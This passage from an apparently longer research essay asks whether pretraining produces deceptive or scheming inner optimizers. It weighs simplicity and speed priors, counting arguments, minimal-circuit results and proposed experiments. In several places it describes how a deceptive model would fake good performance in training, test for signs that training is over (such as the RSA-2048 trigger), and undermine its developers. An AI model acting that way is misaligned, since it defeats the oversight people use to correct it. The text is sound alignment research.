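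Looping departs from accurate prediction and resembles a preference for continuing patterns. But it appears to be common to transformers in general, and larger models loop less, as one would expect if training gradually removes the behavior. Raising the temperature made loops rarer but didn't correct the underlying errors, and the models still wrote much more than they needed to.

Models also copy mistakes in their context. In the n-back task, someone sees a series of letters and has to say whether each one matches the letter n steps earlier. In an experiment reported in *Do Language Models Understand the Cognitive Tasks Given to Them?* (2024), researchers told Gemma 2 27B to compare letters two or three steps apart, but filled its answer history with answers that compared neighbouring letters. The more of these wrong answers the history contained, the more the model went on comparing neighbouring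 letters. Gemma 2 is an old model, but Kwon and colleagues found the same tendency in 2026, when models often repeated stored attempts even when every attempt carried a failing score.

Copying a mistake can be the best prediction. Suppose a transcript shows someone doing the n-back task, with a 10% chance that they misunderstood the instructions and always compare neighbouring letters. On letters where this rule and the correct one give different answers, everyone else gives the neighbour-comparing answer by accident 5% of the time. After one such answer, the probability of a misunderstanding is 0.1/(0.1 + 0.9 × 0.05), or 69%. After two, it is 98%. An accurate predictor should then expect the mistake to continue, whatever the instructions were.

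*Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026) reports that models' answers differed considerably in length and accuracy depending on whether they were made to start with "Okay", "Let" or "To". Some of the models had been trained on answers from both DeepSeek-V3, which works straight through a problem, and DeepSeek-R1, which goes back and corrects itself. If the two tend to open their answers differently, the opening word is evidence about which one is writing, and an accurate predictor should continue in that model's style. But the choice of strategy also depended on irrelevant words in the question, which looks more like a crude heuristic unless those words were also a clue to which model was writing.

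### Experiments that could separate the explanations

Each of these behaviours could come from a proxy objective, from accurate prediction of human text, or from a heuristic with no objective behind it. Asking a model more trick questions won't distinguish these explanations, because all three can produce the same wrong answer.

| Experiment | Proxy objective | Accurate prediction | Heuristic |
|---|---|---|---|
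| Compare the model's probabilities with frequencies in new human text | Typical or repetitive continuations get too much probability in many kinds of text | Probabilities match the frequencies | Mismatches appear only near particular cues |
| Describe the source as unusual, for example a book of riddles without tricks | Little change | A large shift towards the literal answer | A change only if the description disrupts the cue |
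| Allow a plausible ending only if the earlier words are unusual | The model chooses the words that lead to it | The model chooses them only if the source would | The model doesn't prepare for the ending |

The comparison with human text is the most direct, because it removes the effect of the model's own earlier outputs. Researchers could collect documents in which a phrase appears twice in a row and count how often a third repetition follows. If one follows 40% of the time and the model gives it an average probability of 60%, the model overpredicts repetition. This would raise its loss by about 0.08 nats on average in these cases, so training would push against it.

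Existing results bear on the other two. In the n-back experiment, the model kept continuing the wrong answers despite clear instructions and demonstrations. That is evidence against accurate prediction if the instructions should have determined its prediction, but only weak evidence, since the history showed what the respondent was really doing. In the couplet experiments with Qwen-3, which concern preparing for an ending, models seldom adapted the earlier words of a line to the rhyme they were going to use, though an optimizer searching for plausible verse would have good reason to do so.

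Most of these studies tested models further trained as assistants or reasoners, so researchers would need to repeat the tests on base models. To test the claim that training closes the gap, they could also write the training text themselves and train a small transformer on it. The text would consist of sequences that follow a simple pattern, with exceptions that are predictable from an earlier token and occur once in a hundred, ten thousand or a million sequences. Because the researchers would know the correct probability of every token, they could measure how much extra probability the model gives to the pattern as training continues. If Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues are right, the excess should shrink towards zero, but later for rarer exceptions. A heuristic would cause errors on exceptions the model hasn't yet learned. A proxy objective would be the better explanation if the model still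 favoured the pattern when a probe of its hidden states showed that it had clearly learned the exceptions.

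## Which objective is simplest to encode?

When two objectives fit the training text equally well, the loss doesn't favour either, so the outcome depends on what else training favours. In a talk, *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, Hubinger gives the example of a classifier trained on pictures of blue shapes of one kind and red shapes of another kind. When the colours are swapped, the network could classify by shape or by colour. Both rules worked perfectly in training, but he reports that networks always go by colour. A common explanation is that training tends to find solutions with short descriptions. If so, it might also favour learned optimizers whose objectives have short descriptions.

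### What a bit is worth

A simplicity prior puts numbers on this tendency. A solution that takes K bits to describe gets the weight

$$2^{-K}$$

so each extra bit halves the weight. If one solution takes 40 bits and another takes 50, the shorter one has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times the weight. A saving of 20 bits gives odds of about a million to 1.

Shorter solutions are more likely because they leave more bits free. If a coin flip sets each of the 100 bits in a model's description, a solution that requires particular values in 40 of them appears in 2⁶⁰ of the possible strings, while one that requires 50 appears in only 2⁵⁰.

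Hubinger thinks that training on complex goals favours deceptive models by default, and he expresses the size of that bias in bits. A modest intervention might be enough to overcome 10 bits, but if the bias is 10,000 bits, developers might have to rebuild the training process. He doesn't know which figure is closer.

The length of a description also depends on the language it is written in. Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, calls this the main limitation of the theory of induction built on this prior, because some choice of language can make almost anything look simple on finite data. A 10-bit saving is therefore meaningful only in a language that reflects what gradient descent learns easily, and nobody has specified such a language.

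### Why the comparison comes down to the objective

Hubinger's talk divides a model into a world model, an optimization procedure that searches for ways to achieve a goal, and the objective that the procedure serves. Let their lengths be W, S and G bits. The odds between two rivals with the same world model and the same search are

$$\frac{2^{-(W+S+G_1)}}{2^{-(W+S+G_2)}} = 2^{\,G_2-G_1}$$

The world model may take billions of bits to encode, but it cancels out in a comparison of candidate optimizers. The argument is that every candidate has to predict well, which takes the same knowledge of the world whatever its objective. Every candidate also needs machinery for working out how to do a task, so only the objectives are left to compare.

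Objectives can be much shorter than one might expect. A full definition of a paperclip would be long, but a model that knows about the world already has the concept, so its objective only has to refer to it. Hubinger doesn't claim that real models separate knowledge from objectives this neatly. He also takes a shortcut by comparing classes of models by their simplest members.

### Three ways to end up predicting well

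A model can serve the training goal because its weights store the goal itself (internal alignment), because they store a pointer to the goal (corrigible alignment), or because it has another goal and treats good performance as a means to it (deceptive alignment). Hubinger explains these terms with Buck Shlegeris's analogy of a God who is looking for people who follow the Bible. Jesus follows it because he already has God's values. Martin Luther wants to do whatever the Bible requires, so he studies it. Blaise Pascal would rather do mathematics, but he follows the Bible to stay out of hell.

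There is only one way for a model to have exactly the training objective built in. There are several ways for it to pursue whatever a description of that objective specifies, since different descriptions would work equally well. A vast number of other models would follow the training objective only to avoid being penalized in training, and these can have any goal that gives them a reason to avoid the penalty.

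The pointer is the least obvious of the three. A duckling, for example, follows the first thing it sees. This short rule usually picks out its mother, so the duckling doesn't need to hatch with a description of her. If it sees a person first, it follows the person, even if it later learns which bird laid the egg.

A deceptive model does not need to store a description of the training objective, or a pointer to one, in its weights. Each time it runs, it works out what training rewards, which takes computation instead of storage. This strategy works only if the model knows that it is in training.

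Suppose first that developers train a model to satisfy human preferences. Storing that goal directly means storing what people value, which is long and full of exceptions. A pointer to those preferences is shorter, but it has to pick out the right thing. What a particular person says, what the head of the company says and what the computer records as approval are different, and pointing to the wrong one lowers performance in some cases. The deceptive model only needs the simplest long-term goal. As the training goal becomes more complicated, the stored goal and the pointer get longer but the deceptive model's goal doesn't, so Hubinger expects that goal to be the simplest eventually.

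Next-token prediction is different because, as Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues argue, a model that already represents the world needs very few extra bits to store the goal of minimizing the loss. The table uses invented lengths, in bits, to show the pattern.

| Training goal | Goal stored in the weights | Stored pointer to the goal | Simplest other long-term goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfy human preferences | 3,000 | 150 | 40 |
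| Predict the next token | 42 | 42 | 40 |

The deceptive model has an advantage over the pointer of 110 bits in the first row, or odds of about 10³³ to 1, but only 2 bits in the second, or 4 to 1. A slightly different guess about the lengths would reverse the second result.

The argument removes the main reason to expect a deceptive optimizer in a base model, but it doesn't show that the prediction goal is the simplest. Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues claim only that it is about as short as the simplest long-term goals. Even a 10-bit difference would favor the shorter goal by about 1,000 to 1, and no one can measure the length of a goal inside a network nearly that precisely.

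### What exactly does the model predict?

"Minimize the loss" isn't a complete objective for a model in use, because computing the loss requires a true next token and there may not be one. The model also needs a "camera", meaning the source of the data it predicts.

Suppose a user gives a trained model the opening of a news article dated March 2031, and the training text contains no such page. The model might predict what a web crawler would collect in 2031. It might predict how the page would continue if it had appeared in the training set, where it would probably be fiction. Or it might predict what the user, who is testing the model, would type next. All three policies give the same predictions on the training text.

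The predictors on Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues' list differ in how they settle cases that the training data left open. An agent that minimizes its next-token loss has to determine what the training set would contain if it were in training, because otherwise its goal has no meaning once training ends. A model with a fixed physical camera has to store which physical source counts. Either way, the objective has to include extra information, which makes it longer.

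A deceptive model also needs a camera, meaning a way to pick out what it cares about from its model of the world. If it wants paperclips, it has to be able to tell how many there are. But it doesn't need to store anything about where its training data came from, since it can work out which continuation would help it most. Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues worry that "do whatever gets you the most power" could be the shortest description of a plausible way to extend the camera to new cases. They conclude that the likelihood of deception in a predictor depends mainly on whether a camera aimed at text is simpler than one aimed at the deceptive model's goal.

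However, a predictor needs few extra bits to handle these undecided cases unless the developers want one particular answer. Training never tests how the model treats a page from 2031, so a predictor can use whichever camera is shortest to describe among those that fit the training text. The camera problem therefore seems to be more a reason to expect a predictor with an odd idea of what it is predicting than a reason to expect a paperclip-seeker.

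Developers could reduce the problem by collecting data as simply as possible, which would make the intended camera easier to describe. Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues also suggest training a separate camera model that turns information about the world into tokens, so that the main predictor has a simpler target.

### The general inductor

The simplest way to handle cameras may be not to choose one. The general inductor, which averages over every process that could have produced its input, starts each one with a weight from the simplicity prior and multiplies that by the probability the process gave to the text so far:

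$$\text{weight}(h \mid \text{text}) \;\propto\; 2^{-K(h)} \times P_h(\text{text})$$

Suppose hypothesis A, that the source is an English-only website, takes 20 bits to encode, and hypothesis B, that the site publishes in several languages, takes 25. A starts out 32 times as likely as B. Then a French passage appears, with a probability of 0.001 under A and 0.1 under B. This divides the odds for A by 100, from 32 to 0.32, so B is now about 3 times as likely as A.

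Text can change the odds between hypotheses only if they assign it different probabilities. A simulation that reproduces web pages exactly gives the text the same probability as the real web does, so ordinary text can't change the odds between them. A rule such as "my input could come from any place in the world where this text occurs" includes both. Excluding simulated sources would require a further clause defining a real source, which would take more bits to encode without improving any prediction in training. A simplicity prior therefore favours leaving it out.

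In this way, an inductor that aims only at accurate prediction could be fooled by the 99 simulations in the earlier example. To prevent this, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues want a predictor that may be uncertain about its physical camera but is built to rule out simulated ones.

The idealized general inductor, which considers all programs, is impossible to run. Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, trace the literature on scheming to speculation about malign intelligences in this ideal and say that neural networks look nothing like it. Some readers disputed that history. The point about networks is stronger, because a language model has a fixed number of layers in which to produce each prediction and can't weigh every possible source. But the simulation problem requires only a loose description of the source and a model that gives serious weight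 to the possibility that it is in a simulation. Ordinary pretraining doesn't clearly encourage a model to consider that possibility when it predicts the next line of a recipe, but it doesn't clearly rule it out either.

### When the order of learning decides

The argument so far assumes low path dependence, meaning that different training runs end up at much the same solution, the one that is simplest overall. If path dependence is high, the final model depends on which parts developed first and on how much each change improved performance at the time.

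In his talk, Hubinger cites evidence for both high and low path dependence. On the high side, copies of the language model BERT fine-tuned on the same data sometimes generalized very differently, and reinforcement learning runs with identical settings can succeed or fail. On the low side, small networks learning arithmetic can spend a long time with a poor solution and then settle on the exact algorithm. Mingard and colleagues also found that gradient descent produces networks with probabilities similar to those from drawing parameters at random and keeping the draws that fit the data. Hubinger leaned slightly towards low path dependence.

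His argument for deception under high path dependence doesn't rely on short descriptions:

1. Early in training, the model learns proxies for the training goal. In a video game called CoinRun, where the coin was always at the right edge of the level, an agent learned to go right instead of getting the coin.
2. Improving a proxy brings smaller and smaller gains, so gradient descent also puts effort into the model's knowledge of the world.
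3. Eventually that knowledge includes a better account of what training rewards than the proxies provide. Hubinger calls this gap an overhang.
4. Gradient descent can close the gap by perfecting the proxies or by replacing them with a pointer, and both take many small steps. Or it can turn a proxy into a long-term goal, so that the agent wants coins for ever.

The last change is small and improves performance immediately, because an agent that wants coins forever and understands that training could change it has a reason to use everything it knows about the training goal. After that, gradient descent puts almost no pressure on the agent's own goal, since an agent that wanted stamps would perform just as well.

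For a base model, the argument fails at the third step. An overhang would mean that the model could predict the next token better than its output does. But the loss measures exactly that prediction, so at every position gradient descent pushes the model to use its better prediction directly. Hubinger similarly says in the talk that training might easily give a language model the simple goal of prediction. He guesses that pretraining won't produce deceptive models, but he isn't very confident because prediction could turn out to be complex.

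The coin game itself is somewhat encouraging. A commenter on Belrose and Pope's essay recalls that Langosco and colleagues (2023) fixed the problem by moving the coin in a couple of percent of the training levels. Many other strategies would also have fitted the changed levels, but the agent learned the intended one. Ordinary web text should likewise correct a proxy that it often contradicts, but not one that fails only in rare cases.

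### Does a deceptive model get the training goal for free?

One reader of Hubinger's talk objected that a deceptive model has to know what training rewards, or it couldn't pretend to want it. If the model already has that knowledge, "do what training rewards" should be about as short a goal to encode as "make paperclips", so the deceptive model would be no simpler than one that actually pursues what training rewards.

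Hubinger replied that knowing a goal is different from having it as an objective. All the competing models contain the facts needed to work out the training goal. The honest model also needs something in its weights that marks this goal as the one to pursue, while the deceptive model works the goal out again each time. After talking to him, the reader accepted this for the case of low path dependence, where the world model might be extremely compact. It might contain perhaps little more than the laws of physics, with everything else worked out while the model runs.

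That case is very different from a language model, which stores a vast number of facts. Suppose a model's weights already contain a million concepts. Pointing to any one of them, whether "paperclip" or "the next token", takes about 20 bits, since 2²⁰ is about a million. The objection therefore seems correct for prediction, and it supports the claim by Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues that the two goals are about equally short. It is weaker for human preferences, because the model may have no single concept that matches what the developers want, and pointing to the nearest one would give the wrong goal.

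### Counting goals is not counting networks

The story about Jesus and the many Pascals suggests a quicker argument. A huge number of goals would lead a model to fake good behaviour, and only a few would make it genuinely good, so training will probably produce a faker. Belrose and Pope reply that the same reasoning would show that neural networks never learn anything general. Their example is a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. There are 100 million possible questions and 19,999 possible answers, so the number of functions that get the 992 examples right has more than 430 million digits. Almost all of those functions are useless on new questions, but trained networks do generalize.

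Training can also reach bad solutions. Tom Goldstein and colleagues rewarded a network for doing badly on data outside its training set, and found parameter settings that fitted the training data almost perfectly but did little better than a coin flip on new data. Ordinary training reached 98.5% on the new data, even though bad settings lay close by.

Belrose and Pope conclude that counting goes wrong by treating every possibility as equally likely. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) makes the same criticism with Bertrand's paradox, in which the chance that a random chord of a circle is longer than a side of an inscribed equilateral triangle depends on how the chord is chosen. The chance is one third if you pick the chord's two ends at random, one half if you pick its midpoint at random along a radius, and one quarter if you pick its midpoint at random inside the circle. Similarly,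 the chance that a random goal has a given property depends on how one describes the space of goals.

Defenders of the counting argument say they never meant to count all functions equally. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argues in a comment on the essay that counting and simplicity are two views of one argument, since a short specification leaves more bits that can take any value. Hubinger answered the parody in the same way. There may be endless ways to memorize a set of points that lie on a line, but there are also endless programs that draw the line, once one counts programs with useless extra bits. Drawing the line takes fewer bits, so more programs of a given length draw the line than memorize the points. A weighted count therefore correctly predicts that networks generalize.

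With this reply the method still works, but its conclusion depends entirely on the weights, and another commenter asked what the counting still adds. It can change the result, because the class with the simplest member may not have the largest total weight. Suppose the prediction goal takes 40 bits and there are 1,024 unrelated long-term goals that take 45 bits each. Prediction outweighs each of them by 32 to 1, but together they outweigh it by 32 to 1. The shortcut in Hubinger's talk would miss this if it compared only one member of each class. But prediction also comes in many versions, because training accepts any camera that fits the training text, and those versions would have to be added up too. Nobody has a principled way to do either sum for a real network.

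The defenders' argument also depends on the rivals being capable of deception. Byrnes points out that a model that schemes can have any goal and still give the right answers in training. He adds that the agents in the coin game are far from capable of this, and he is unsure how well it describes today's language models. Hubinger said in the same discussion that he worried mainly about deception arising after pretraining.

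### Networks don't search over programs

A simplicity prior ranks programs of different lengths. Belrose objected in the debate over the essay that gradient descent does not, because it adjusts the parameters of one circuit whose structure, size and run time are fixed. Hubinger replied that one can easily restrict the formal argument to algorithms of a fixed size.

A bias towards simple functions can arise even when all programs have the same length. For example, a very small network might have two parameters, a and b, each of which can be −1, 0 or 1, and output a × b × x. Of the nine possible settings, five make the output always zero, two make it x, and two make it −x. If each setting is equally likely, the constant function gets 5/9 of the probability, even though every setting has the same length. In a large network, many more parameters can vary without changing what the network computes,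 so the differences in probability between functions can be enormous.

That is a bias over functions, however, and it need not rank goals the way the three-part division assumes. Belrose and Pope doubt that networks store a goal in a separate place where it could be swapped without changing the rest of the network. They quote Beren Millidge, who argues that this separation is inefficient because the model has to keep information irrelevant to its current goal in case another goal needs it. Training usually gets better results by specializing.

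They also doubt that a stored objective would settle how a model behaves. Their example is a hospital planner in which a language model proposes N ways to carry out an operation, and a classifier picks the one least likely to lead to a lawsuit. If N is huge, the planner finds odd plans that fool the classifier, such as cleaning the operating room forever and never operating, rather than hacking or blackmailing people to avoid lawsuits. The inner objective shifts the choice among the plans the language model tends to propose, so the system's behavior depends on both parts.

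These objections damage the bit-counting argument, because if G has no separate existence, nothing is left to compare after W and S cancel. They are less conclusive about scheming itself. Belrose and Pope put the chance that scheming emerges spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less. That seems too confident, since most of their essay shows that the arguments for scheming are weak, which isn't strong evidence that scheming won't happen. They give direct evidence only briefly, pointing out that networks prefer functions whose outputs change little when the inputs change a little, while a schemer has to change its behaviour abruptly when it sees a subtle sign that it can get away with misbehaving.

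### What recent work says about simplicity bias

Newer research supports the idea that networks are biased towards simple functions, although studies define "simple" differently. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (2026) reviews evidence that common network designs strongly favour structured, compressible functions even before training. It describes a 2025 study by Mingard and colleagues in which the probability of getting a function from random parameters fell roughly exponentially with its complexity, as 2⁻ᴷ would predict. But the researchers used stand-ins for complexity, because the length of the shortest program can't be computed in general. The bias also isn't universal, since it weakened when they moved the network into what they call a "chaotic" regime, and the network then generalized worse.

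Musat connects simplicity to weight decay, a standard technique that shrinks a network's parameters slightly at every training step. He proves that for a certain kind of transformer, one that applies the same block repeatedly and stores its weights with fixed precision δ, the smallest weights that can compute a function f satisfy

$$\min \frac{\lVert\theta\rVert_p^p}{\delta^p} \;\sim\; \frac{K(f)}{\log_2 K(f)}$$

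Here K(f) is the length of the shortest program for f, and the left side is the sum of the absolute values of the weights, each raised to the power p. The logarithm appears because describing a network with n non-zero weights requires listing where each one sits, which takes about log₂ n bits per weight. Conversely, the pattern of which weights are zero can store a program at the same rate, so keeping the weights small is nearly the same as keeping the program short.

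This is the closest thing to a proof that ordinary training practice favours short programs, but it can't show which of two goals of similar length training would favour. The symbol ∼ means that the ratio of the two sides approaches 1 as programs get longer. For a program of a million bits, the formula gives about 50,000 weights of the smallest non-zero size, and saving 10 bits is equivalent to removing about half of one such weight. Even a 1% error in the formula at that length would be equivalent to 10,000 bits. The result also describes only the best possible solution, not how training reaches it. And it requires a looped network, whereas a standard language model makes each prediction in a single pass.

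Musat also asked whether drawing weights at random produces something like the simplicity prior in these networks, and got a partly negative answer. As the networks grow without limit, random draws give either almost no networks with small weights or almost only networks that never output anything. Mingard and colleagues had found that random draws do match a simplicity prior in networks without loops, so the answer seems to depend on the network's design.

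Classical learning theory has a proof that choosing from a simple class of models leads to good generalization. Newer accounts say that an individual trained network is simple, and *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) argues that no comparable proof covers this case. It also discusses work that traces the simplicity bias to ReLU, a common activation function that turns negative numbers into zero. That bias works well for image classification but badly for data in tables. What counts as simple for a network depends partly on its components, so a short description in English or in code may be a poor guide to it.

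None of these studies compares objectives, because they measure functions, and an accuracy-seeker and a well-behaved paperclip-seeker compute the same function on all the training text. To test the argument directly, researchers would need networks in which they can locate an objective and see how much of the network it occupies. The small circuits that fit a rule to the numbers in their context don't help, because the one-layer version has squared error built into its arithmetic, so its objective has no separate length to measure.

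## Which objective is cheapest to compute?

A short program can take an enormous amount of time to run. For example, a few lines of code could play perfect chess by trying every possible continuation, but no computer could finish running them. A simplicity prior gives such programs a high weight. Schmidhuber (2002) pointed out in *The Speed Prior* that the ideal theory of induction therefore gives high probability to some data that are extremely hard to compute. A speed prior counts running time as well as length, so it may rank learned optimizers differently than a simplicity prior does.

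### The price of a step

The computer scientist Leonid Levin proposed a weighting that adds the logarithm of a program's running time to its length:

$$\text{cost} = K + \log_2 t \qquad\qquad \text{weight} = 2^{-\text{cost}} = \frac{2^{-K}}{t}$$

K is the length in bits and t is the number of steps. Doubling the number of steps counts the same as adding one bit of length. A goal that is 10 bits shorter is therefore still favored by 2⁹, or 512, to 1 if it makes the model take twice as many steps. It loses its advantage only if it makes the model take at least 1,024 times as many steps.

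This penalty is mild, but a predictor that uses this kind of prior can learn well. *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors* (2016) proves that when data follow a fixed rule whose running time is at most a power of the data's length, the number of errors grows only with the logarithm of that length.

A steeper penalty can reverse the ranking. Suppose every 10,000 steps add one bit to a model's total. The table compares a model whose goal is accurate prediction with two models whose goals are 10 bits shorter. It omits the parts of the description they share, and the model with the lowest total ranks first.

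| Model | Goal (bits) | Steps | Levin's cost | Steeper cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wants accurate predictions | 50 | 1,000,000 | 69.9 | 150 |
| Shorter goal, twice the steps | 40 | 2,000,000 | 60.9 | 240 |
| Shorter goal, 0.1% more steps | 40 | 1,001,000 | 59.9 | 140.1 |

The rival that takes twice as long beats the accurate predictor under Levin's weighting but loses to it by 90 bits under the steeper one. The rival that takes 0.1% longer wins under both. The accurate predictor would beat this second rival only if the penalty were more than one bit per 100 steps, and the predictor's own million steps would then carry a penalty of over 10,000 bits.

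### The extra step

A model whose goal is to make paperclips may be slower than one whose goal is to predict, because at every prediction it has to work out that predicting well serves its goal, a step that a direct predictor skips. *Musings on the Speed Prior* (Hubinger, 2022) describes planning to deceive as one step removed from planning to do the task.

Carlsmith lists two further sources of extra computation. A schemer has to keep checking whether it is time to stop pretending, which is hard if people set traps for it, and it may also work on undermining its developers in the meantime. Both seem to require less computation in pretraining, because the best deceptive output there is the accurate prediction, so the model has no cover story to keep consistent.

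Carlsmith also gives rough numbers for this comparison. He imagines a 1,000-layer network that takes up to 10,000 sequential steps for each input, and supposes that deciding to perform well takes ten of them, or about 0.1% of the computation. He estimates that storing a concept such as honesty takes at most 0.0001% of the parameters in a trillion-parameter model. He concludes that the extra reasoning probably matters more than the parameters a simpler goal saves, but that other influences, such as how early developers stop training, could easily outweigh both effects.

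This conclusion depends on treating a share of computation as roughly comparable to a share of parameters. Levin's weighting leads to the opposite conclusion, because 0.1% more time adds about 0.0014 bits, while a millionth of a trillion parameters is a million numbers that each take several bits to store.

The disagreement matters less for a base model, because "the next token" and "paperclips" are probably about equally easy to specify. If the ulterior goal is no shorter to specify, even a tiny slowdown counts against it, but a tiny slowdown may not determine what training produces.

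Memory could reduce the computation further. Hubinger notes that a model able to store its conclusions could work out once what training rewards and look it up afterwards. Carlsmith replies that the stored conclusion would take up space, much as a stored goal does. Gradient descent might also keep the conclusion and remove the goal that led to it. In a base model, this would leave a network that predicts well and has no ulterior goal.

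### Can the smallest circuit be a schemer?

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, turned this intuition into a mathematical question in *Open question* (2018). He asked whether the smallest Boolean circuit (a fixed arrangement of logic gates) that solves a problem could be a "daemon", meaning an optimizer that does the task well only because doing so currently serves its own goals.

He suspected that it could not. If a circuit works out whether it should predict well before predicting someone's behaviour, a smaller circuit could leave out that step and just predict well. The smaller circuit would also have no way to conclude later that it should not.

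This is hard to prove. The natural method would be to construct a smaller circuit from any daemon, but a daemon's reasoning could be so scrambled that no efficient procedure could find the part to remove. The argument also needs a precise definition of a daemon, which Christiano didn't have.

Hubinger attempted a counterexample in *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* (2019). It works as follows:

1. Take a set of tasks so varied that the smallest circuit for them learns how to do each task when it meets it. Suppose hard-coding a solution takes 10,000 gates per task and a general learning procedure takes a million. Learning is then smaller once there are more than 100 tasks.
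2. Suppose that on one of these tasks, the learning procedure finds a deceptive model and runs it.
3. Combine the tasks into one large task, in which chance decides at the start which of them the circuit faces.
4. The smallest circuit that does well enough on the combined task is the one that did well enough on average before. It therefore still runs the deceptive model when the bad task comes up.

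The second step is plausible because the fastest way to search for a model doesn't necessarily find the model that runs fastest. A quick search finds whatever is easiest to reach, which is probably a simple model, and simple models may be deceptive.

One commenter noticed that the proof still works if any other property replaces "deceptive", and that it never uses the assumption about learning. The formal part shows only that a set of tasks can be turned into a single task, so the argument depends on the first two steps. Another commenter doubted the first step, arguing that people use machine learning when they don't know enough to write good heuristics, but the smallest circuit could have those heuristics built in. Hubinger replied that some families of problems are too large for built-in heuristics. For example, he would be surprised if anything beat a method like gradient descent at finding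 the lowest point of an arbitrary bowl-shaped function.

Some predictors contain learning procedures, such as circuits that fit a rule to the numbers in the model's context. But those circuits search only over matrices, which cannot scheme. Hubinger's scenario requires an inner search over programs complex enough to have goals.

In 2022, he still thought that circuit size might be the right measure. Running time alone can't define a prior, because infinitely many programs take the same number of steps and their weights would not add up to a finite total, so someone has to choose how to balance speed against simplicity. Circuit size needs no such choice, since the number of gates is itself a kind of description length. By the 2024 debate over Belrose and Pope's essay, he had given up this hope, writing that circuit priors don't get rid of deceptive alignment and that he now expected more from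 experiments than from theory.

### Storing a goal or working it out again

An anonymous researcher was more optimistic in *The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive* (2022), which compares three designs for a learned optimizer.

| Design | What its weights contain | Compared with the honest design |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | A good proxy for the training goal | |
| Simple deceptive | The simplest possible goal | Shorter but slower, because it has to work out the training goal in every episode |
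| Fast deceptive | Both goals, and a test of whether training is over | Slightly longer and slightly slower |

The fast deceptive design does worse than the honest one however speed and simplicity are weighted. Its test might be whether anyone has factored RSA-2048, a number too large to factor today. The honest design doesn't need the test, so it is both simpler and faster.

The result for the simple deceptive design depends on whether storing the training goal takes more computation than working it out again. In the post, the researcher argues that storing usually takes less, because searching for an answer means considering several wrong ones first, but admits that this intuition is vague. It is more convincing for next-token prediction than for most goals, because the training goal is so short that leaving it out saves little. Like the bit-counting argument, the comparison assumes that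 a network keeps its goal separate from its search.

The post also proposes training a model with very little computation time at first, then adding time in small steps until it performs well. A deceptive design must solve the same task as an honest one and do extra reasoning, so the honest one should succeed first. A review, *Getting up to speed on the speed prior in 2022*, gives reasons to doubt that this would work on varied tasks. The method would take a great deal of computation. If the steps were too large, both designs could become possible at once, and "performs well" is too vague to identify when the first one succeeds.

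### What a transformer pays

A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so it takes the same time to make each prediction whatever its parameters are. In *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, Hubinger describes speed in machine learning as more of a hard cap than a gradual preference. Gradient descent therefore doesn't directly reward a transformer for needing fewer steps, which is part of the objection that speed priors don't describe real networks.

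An ulterior goal can still have a cost, because it takes up capacity. Neurons that work out how to get paperclips can't also help with grammar or geography. As a rough illustration, suppose that doubling a model's capacity lowers its loss by 0.1 nats. Giving up 0.1% of its capacity would then raise the loss by

$$0.1 \times \log_2 \frac{1}{0.999} \approx 0.00014 \text{ nats per token}$$

This penalty is about 30 times that of the earlier proxy that failed on one token in a million, and it would apply to every kind of text. It is still very small, and several features of transformers could make it smaller.

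The neurons in a layer work in parallel, so the model could use a few to reason about the goal and the rest to work on the prediction, as long as it reached the conclusion in time to affect the output. Attention also lets later positions read a conclusion the model reached at the start of a passage, which saves neurons but not layers. If the model reaches the conclusion in layer 10 at the first position, later positions can't use it before layer 11.

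Easy predictions also leave spare capacity. The 2022 review reports Paul Colognese's argument that a limit on maximum running time leaves room for deception on inputs that don't need the full time, whereas a penalty on average running time discourages wasted computation on every input. A transformer's fixed depth works like a limit on maximum running time. Deception would still have to compete for the spare capacity, though, because training also rewards the model for using it to prepare for later tokens.

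Measured trade-offs are only indirect evidence about how much an ulterior goal would worsen a model's predictions. Preparing for later tokens raised GPT-2 small's next-token loss by about 0.02 nats, so different uses of capacity do compete. But that preparation lowers the loss on later tokens, while reasoning about paperclips would not. Hubinger also mentions findings that models with very different ratios of width to depth perform about equally well. He takes this to suggest that developers could penalize depth heavily without losing performance. It also suggests that a model could use extra width to make up for the few steps taken up by an ulterior goal, in which case the goal would have little effect on its predictions.

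A more direct experiment would train small models that are identical except that some also have to do an unrelated ten-step calculation at every position. The difference in their next-token loss would be a measurement to compare with Carlsmith's estimate.

### What a heavy speed penalty would remove

Developers could add their own time penalty, for example by letting a model stop at an early layer and penalizing it for each layer it uses. But search also takes time, so Hubinger and colleagues expected a time penalty to favour heuristics learned during training over search at run time. They also conjectured that neither the smallest nor the shallowest circuit for a problem can be a mesa-optimizer. A penalty strong enough to remove an optimizer that seeks paperclips might therefore also remove the chess search that helps a model predict a grandmaster's moves.

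A very heavy penalty on computation leads to a lookup table, which is useless on any input it doesn't contain. Milder penalties can also produce shortcuts that fail in new situations. Hubinger's example is a model that learns to simulate balls bouncing in a box. With 100 balls, 4,950 pairs might collide. If the balls rarely leave their places during training and each has six neighbours, the model can check only the 300 neighbouring pairs. This is much faster and works perfectly in training, but it fails once the balls start to mix.

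Carlsmith also cites double descent, a pattern in which a model's errors on new data fall as the model gets larger, then rise, then fall again. The errors peak at about the size where the model can just fit its training data, so choosing the smallest model that fits would give some of the worst results. This is weaker evidence about pretraining than it seems. One commenter pointed out that such experiments usually vary a network's width, which barely changes how many steps the network computes in sequence. He also relays the objection that today's language models don't fit their training data exactly, so they aren't at that peak.

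Even a moderate time penalty wouldn't necessarily favour accuracy as the objective. Hubinger and colleagues call such a penalty a "double-edged sword" because it also favours proxies that take little computation, even when these perform somewhat worse. Plausibility may be such a proxy in text prediction, so a heavy time penalty could make a learned optimizer less likely to pursue paperclips and more likely to pursue plausibility.

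## Could an inner optimizer in a predictor care about outcomes in the world?

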